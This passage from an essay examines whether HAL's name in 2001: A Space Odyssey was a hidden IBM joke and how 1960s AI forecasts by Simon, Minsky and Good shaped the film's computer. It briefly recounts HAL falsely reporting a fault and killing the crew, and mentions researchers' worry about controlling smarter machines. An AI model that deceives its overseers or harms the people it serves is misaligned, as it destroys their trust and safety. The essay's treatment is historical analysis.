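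Kubrick's denial therefore matters more. *A Slight Misdirection* (2014), a post on a film blog, quotes it at length but without a date or source. Fehlinger says it comes from a newspaper interview. Kubrick said that a cryptographer pointed out the match after seeing the film. He called it "a pure coincidence" and "an almost inconceivable coincidence", and explained that HAL's name came from heuristic and algorithmic, "the two methods of computer programming".

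The blogger suspects Kubrick was teasing. Programmers have to write heuristics as algorithms too, so the two are not really separate methods, and Kubrick's wording seems to invite doubt. But a director loosely summarizing what an expert once told him would sound much the same, and people caught out by a real coincidence also tend to remark on how unlikely it is.

Leonard Wheat, who interpreted the film as a triple allegory in a 2000 book, did not believe Kubrick. He too called such an accident "almost inconceivable", and put the odds against it at 8,788 to 1. Abrams thinks the denials are an example of Kubrick's "signature misdirection", though he accepts that nobody will ever know for certain. As a motive, he suggests that Kubrick, who was Jewish, could have used HAL to allude to the IBM punch-card machines that helped Nazi Germany register and deport Jews. Kubrick liked wordplay and dark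 jokes, as *Dr. Strangelove* shows, but Abrams takes the history from Edwin Black's 2001 book and cites no evidence that Kubrick knew this history in 1965.

Fehlinger also found a resemblance in the nameplates. HAL's is part blue and part black, with the name on one side and the number on the other, much like the plate on an IBM 7094, a large computer of the early 1960s, but the lettering is different. A designer who wanted HAL to look like a real computer might have copied the leading manufacturer's style even if HAL's name was not derived from IBM's.

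### Working out the odds

Wheat's figure is easy to reproduce. There are 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 possible strings of three letters. (Kubrick had already used roughly this number in *Dr. Strangelove*, where a general complains that a three-letter code has seventeen thousand permutations.) Two of these strings are one step away from IBM: HAL, one step back, and JCN, one step forward. The chance of drawing either of them at random is

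2 / 17,576 = 1 / 8,788

Kubrick did not draw letters at random, since most of the 17,576 possible three-letter strings are unpronounceable and the actors had to use this one in conversation. "Hal" is an ordinary short form of Harold or Henry, which suits a machine that chats with the crew. If Kubrick wanted a short male name to replace Athena and had fifty to choose from, the chance of his picking Hal by accident would be 1 in 50. The acronym skips "programmed" and takes two letters from "algorithmic", so it looks as though somebody fitted it to a name he already had, but that would be just as true if Kubrick simply liked the name Hal.

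The other difficulty is that people noticed the match afterwards. Nobody predicted before the film came out that its computer would be one letter away from IBM. If the name had been one letter away from RCA or NBC, somebody would have found that too and built a theory on it. With ten familiar three-letter firms and a shift in either direction, there are twenty strings that would have caused a stir:

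20 / 17,576 ≈ 1 / 879

Jennings shows how common such accidents are with ordinary words: STAR shifts to TUBS, and ADDER to BEEFS.

The best argument that HAL's name was a deliberate joke is that the match is with IBM in particular. IBM was the leading computer manufacturer and was advising on the film's computer, and Kubrick was asking for its help just before he dropped the name Athena. A match with a television network would have been much less striking, but a count of three-letter strings leaves out this difference.

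The ratio that Good and Turing used at Bletchley shows how much depends on the assumptions. If Kubrick meant to hide IBM in the name by shifting its letters, he was almost certain to end up with HAL, because nobody can pronounce JCN. Suppose the odds against such a joke seemed to be 99 to 1 before the match was known. If the chance of an accidental match was 1 in 50, the match multiplies the odds of a joke by 50, which still leaves them at about 2 to 1 against. If the chance was 1 in 879, the odds become about 9 to 1 in favour. The starting odds, the fifty names and the ten firms are all guesses. Wheat's number depends on similar choices, and it looks decisive only because they are not visible.

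The letters of 1966 are better evidence than any of these figures. Jennings argues that Kubrick would hardly have planted a jibe at IBM while taking such care not to offend it. That is reasonable, but Kubrick wrote to Caras almost a year after the name had changed, so he could have made the joke first and worried about it later. It is more telling that he asked only about the plot, though he was anxious that IBM might feel cheated. If he had known that moving each letter of HAL forward by one gives IBM, this was the time to mention it, before Caras assured the company that HAL was obviously not one of its machines.

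Kubrick might have kept quiet to protect the joke, even from Caras. Abrams asks why Kubrick didn't rename the computer to remove the connection. That would have been expensive by August 1966, since the actors had been calling it Hal on camera for months. If Kubrick learned of the match only from someone who had seen the film, as he said, it was too late to change the name.

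## How far the optimism of 1960s AI research shaped HAL

HAL talks, reads lips and judges the crew's moods in a story set only 33 years after the film came out. Kubrick and Clarke may have given HAL these abilities because they believed what researchers were predicting. Danny Yee, reviewing Stork's *HAL's Legacy* in January 1997, wrote that the pair's failed predictions about HAL "reflect the predictive failures of the discipline more than their own errors". If he is right, leading researchers must have expected a machine like HAL by 2001, and their expectations must have influenced the script.

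### The forecasts

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped to found AI research, made one of the boldest predictions. He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* takes the sentence from his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up many early forecasts in the original publications, dates it to 1960. Simon's deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985.

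Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant machines with human-level intelligence, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-movers or serving customers face to face. But comparative advantage depends on relative cost, so people can keep a job that a machine could also do if the machine is worth more in other work. Simon began his sentence about machines with "Technologically" and his list of human jobs with "Economically", so he does seem to have meant machines with human-level intelligence.

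In 1961 Minsky, then 33, said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Kubrick had finished filming the actors by then, so the 1967 prediction is evidence of what Minsky believed, not of what Kubrick had read.

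Good changed his estimate several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half:

20 / 1.5 ≈ 13 years, or 1972

20 × 1.5 = 30 years, or 1989

In 1962 Good estimated that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, a machine with a baby's intelligence would be mostly a matter of money, and a baby Newton would cost only slightly more. He was less exact in his 1965 paper, where he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century". By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

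HAL is well within these forecasts. He became operational in 1992 according to the film and in 1997 according to the novel, and he is not ultraintelligent. If Kubrick had taken Simon's predictions or Good's from 1962 literally, a computer like HAL would have been old-fashioned by 2001.

Other experts were more cautious, and most early papers on AI made no dated predictions. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that computers found pattern recognition, judgment and insight unusually difficult, and that such tasks might need a different type of machine. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, told readers of *Fortune* about "the colossal job that remains to be done". In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field in a report called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the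 time.

In the earliest survey Muehlhauser found, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists were asked when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, or by 1992, the year HAL starts work in the film. Another 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Computer scientists may have become a little less optimistic between 1965 and 1972, but probably only a confident and much-quoted minority expected a machine like HAL by 2001.

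The best-known forecast is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. The Los Angeles Times (1997) repeated the quotation to show how far AI had fallen short of HAL. Minsky denied saying it, and the *Life* reporter was careless, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". The article also came out two years after the film.

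### Minsky's answer about speech

Minsky's published optimism is hard to reconcile with the answer he recalled giving, in his 2011 Web of Stories interview, that computers would speak well by 2001 but understand little. In 1967 he thought that few compartments of intellect would remain beyond machines within a generation, so he should have expected computers to understand speech by 2001. Stork, who knew him, wrote after Minsky's death that Minsky had expected "rapid and broad progress" in making computers speak, see, reason and have common sense.

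Hindsight probably influenced the memory, because Minsky also remembered his views on AI's timetable as more cautious than they appear in his writings of the 1960s. He told Stork in the 1990s that around 1970 he had believed in "realism", which he illustrated with a remark by his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find of Minsky quoting this remark is from 1981, when most researchers had already learned how hard the problem was.

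The conversation is plausible. According to *HAL Origins*, Clarke was not sure that computers would produce natural-sounding speech by 2001, so the film-makers had a reason to ask. Minsky may also have given a two-part answer, and Kubrick needed only the first part. Kubrick wanted a talking computer, and if he heard that the voices would be very good, he could easily have gone away satisfied, as Bernstein reported he did.

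### From the laboratory to the script

Clarke named Minsky and Good in the novel. Chapter 16, as summarised by the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, traces HAL to three breakthroughs in computing, about twenty years apart: vacuum tubes in the 1940s, solid-state microelectronics in the 1960s and neural networks in the 1980s. A neural network is a web of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learns by changing the strength of the connections between them. In Clarke's fictional 1980s, Minsky and Good showed how such networks could be "generated automatically", by a kind of self-replication, "in accordance with any arbitrary learning program". Engineers could then grow an artificial brain much as a human brain develops. Nobody would ever know exactly how any one of these brains worked, because the details were millions of times too complex to understand.

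Good is a natural choice because he had written in 1959 that it might be possible to "copy the structure of the brain without understanding it", which is very close to Clarke's idea. In his 1965 paper, he tried "to take more of the magic out of the brain" with a theory of how groups of nerve cells work together. Minsky is an odder choice. He had built an early neural network simulator, but in 1969, a year after the novel came out, he and Seymour Papert published a book that proved how little simple networks could do. Funding for research on them soon almost disappeared.

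Clarke evidently knew how researchers divided their field. In 1963 Shannon described three approaches to machine intelligence: exact procedures, heuristics and imitation of the nervous system. Clarke gave HAL all three, combining heuristics with algorithms in the computer's full name and adding neural networks in the novel.

The chapter does not show that Minsky or Good gave HAL his abilities. In July 1965, Noyes's office had listed speech, chess and control of life support as functions of the ship's computer. It is unclear when Clarke wrote the passage about neural networks, and he could have added it later to explain a machine he and Kubrick had already invented.

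HAL's last song, the music-hall number "Daisy Bell", has a clearer origin in real research. The Register's article on *2001* notes that an IBM 704 computer had sung it in a synthesised voice in 1961. The match is unlikely to be chance, since there are thousands of old songs and computers had sung very few of them. The usual story is that Clarke heard the machine on a visit to Bell Laboratories in 1962. If so, the idea came to the film through Clarke and from something a computer had already done, not from forecasts or the advisers Kubrick later consulted.

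Kubrick cited researchers to explain why HAL has emotions. He told Kloman in *In 2001, Will Love Be a Seven-letter Word?* (*The New York Times*, 14 April 1968) that "most advanced computer technologists" felt computers more intelligent than men might have emotions. He said emotions could be "a useful short-cut to forming attitudes". In another interview, quoted in Far Out Magazine's *Stanley Kubrick’s astute prediction regarding the future of AI*, he said that most advanced computer theorists believed it "inevitable" that a machine which was cleverer than people and learned from experience would develop feelings such as fear, love and hate.

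Kubrick named none of these theorists, and Simon, Minsky and Good did not mention emotions in their forecasts. Good remarked on computers with personality traits only after Kubrick had given HAL feelings. Kubrick may have met some experts who agreed with him and then described them as "most" theorists.

### What Kubrick and Clarke decided for themselves

Even before the advisers became involved, Clarke believed that machines might think. Minsky said that Clarke had been interested in artificial intelligence "all along", and Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*, published in 1962, has a chapter called "The Obsolescence of Man" about machines that overtake their makers. He may have got his expectations from the same researchers' earlier work, in which case the field's optimism reached HAL through his reading before any adviser visited the studio.

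The way Kubrick used experts also suggests that he started from his own ideas. In *The Film Director as Superstar*, he told Gelmis that he had read several hundred books for a planned film on Napoleon and had an arrangement with the Oxford historian Felix Markham, who answered questions that arose from the reading. Minsky described much the same treatment, saying that Kubrick wanted to get the background right.

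Kubrick overruled expert opinion, including Clarke's, when a good scene required it. *Happy Birthday, HAL* (Garfinkel, 1997) reports that Clarke did not believe computers would ever read lips, because a picture of a speaker's face does not hold enough information. Clarke didn't want the lip-reading scene in the film, but Kubrick insisted on it for dramatic effect. Stork told the same story in *HAL's abilities sometimes exceed computer reality* (Wurth), and added that a professional lip-reader had tried to follow the astronauts' conversation and failed. Both accounts come from Stork, who had worked with Clarke on *HAL's Legacy*, so the story rests on what Clarke told one man some thirty years later. Still, Clarke had no obvious reason to invent a disagreement over a famous scene in his own film.

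The plot depends on this ability more than on any other, yet no forecast is known to have suggested it.

Kubrick first filmed HAL and Poole playing pentominoes, a board game, but switched to chess because he thought viewers would better appreciate how hard it was. Murray Campbell, who helped build IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, argued in *HAL's Legacy* that HAL plays in a human style, setting a trap suited to his opponent, as researchers in the 1960s might have expected a computer to play. But HAL plays this way because Kubrick copied the position from a game between two people.

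HAL's size does not follow the forecasts either. In the novel, Clarke wrote that machines as intelligent as people "need be no larger than office desks", and Con Pederson had told Kubrick to expect something smaller still. Kubrick instead built a room, which made a much better scene than a desk would have, because a man could float inside the computer while pulling out its memory.

The forecasts can explain HAL's abilities, or at least why an intelligent audience might accept them, but they do not explain his breakdown. Simon and Minsky predicted machines that would do more and more of what people do, and neither predicted that such a machine would report a false fault and kill its crew. Researchers did worry about control. IEEE Computer Society's *Marvin Lee Minsky* quotes Minsky, without a date, as wondering whether people "could retain some sort of control of the machines" once the machines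 were more intelligent than people. That worry does not fit HAL, because Bowman outwits him.

HAL's breakdown also changed more than his abilities did while Kubrick and Clarke were writing. Athena could already talk and play chess. In one early draft, described in The Register's article, a second, friendly HAL tells Bowman that the first has become "dangerously unreliable" and that Bowman is right to disconnect him. The two writers seem to have been trying out different dramatic solutions.

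Clarke and Kubrick also explained HAL's breakdown differently. Clarke blamed HAL's contradictory orders. Kubrick, in the interview quoted by Far Out Magazine, said that HAL went through "an acute emotional crisis" when he was faced with proof that he could be wrong and refused to believe it. Kubrick's explanation owes something to what he believed about research, since only a machine with emotions can have an emotional crisis. But he would still have had to invent a machine too proud to admit a mistake, even if every computer theorist had expected machines to have feelings.

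### HAL in 1997 and in 2026

Clarke had given 12 January 1997 as the date HAL became operational, and computer scientists marked it by asking how far they had got. In *HAL Origins*, Stork wrote that they had matched or surpassed HAL in areas that could be "narrowly defined", including chess, speech, hardware and planning. This was generous, since earlier in the essay he said that computers were not good at planning and could not speak whole sentences convincingly. Computer scientists fell far short of HAL in language understanding and common sense. Stork told the local newspaper in Urbana's county that the film-makers "were optimistic, or the field was much harder than we expected".

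Garfinkel assessed HAL's abilities one by one for *Wired*. He expected computers to recognise continuous speech by 2001. He thought separate programs could already perform each of HAL's visual tasks, but no single system could perform them all. He expected real understanding to take another 10 to 30 years. Researchers in the 1960s had believed they lacked only faster computers, but by 1997 they had much faster computers and still did not know how to build a HAL. Stork reports that Minsky blamed early success, which had made researchers overconfident, so that they moved on to practical problems before they understood learning and reasoning in general.

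Wolfram (1997), in *HAL Isn't Here?*, disagreed that Kubrick and Clarke had been too optimistic. He told a birthday celebration in Illinois that the absence of thinking machines was "basically just an accident" and could have gone either way. His view was unusual, and in 2018 he recalled how low expectations had been at the event, where almost nobody wanted to mention general AI.

By December 2026, machines have most of the abilities on Wolfram's 2018 list of what HAL does. They hold fluent spoken conversations, recognise faces, discuss drawings, make plans and beat every human chess player. A single model can now do many of these things and understand ordinary language well enough to act on it, which is what Stork and Garfinkel had found missing. Lip-reading programs have outscored professionals on television footage, so Clarke was wrong about "ever", though reading any conversation reliably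 without sound is still difficult. No computer has run a crewed ship to another planet. As Bowman says of HAL, nobody knows whether a machine that talks about its feelings has any. Today's systems are neural networks that learn from examples, and their makers understand only part of how they work. In this respect they are closer to the machine Clarke credited to Minsky and Good than to the heuristics and algorithms in HAL's name.
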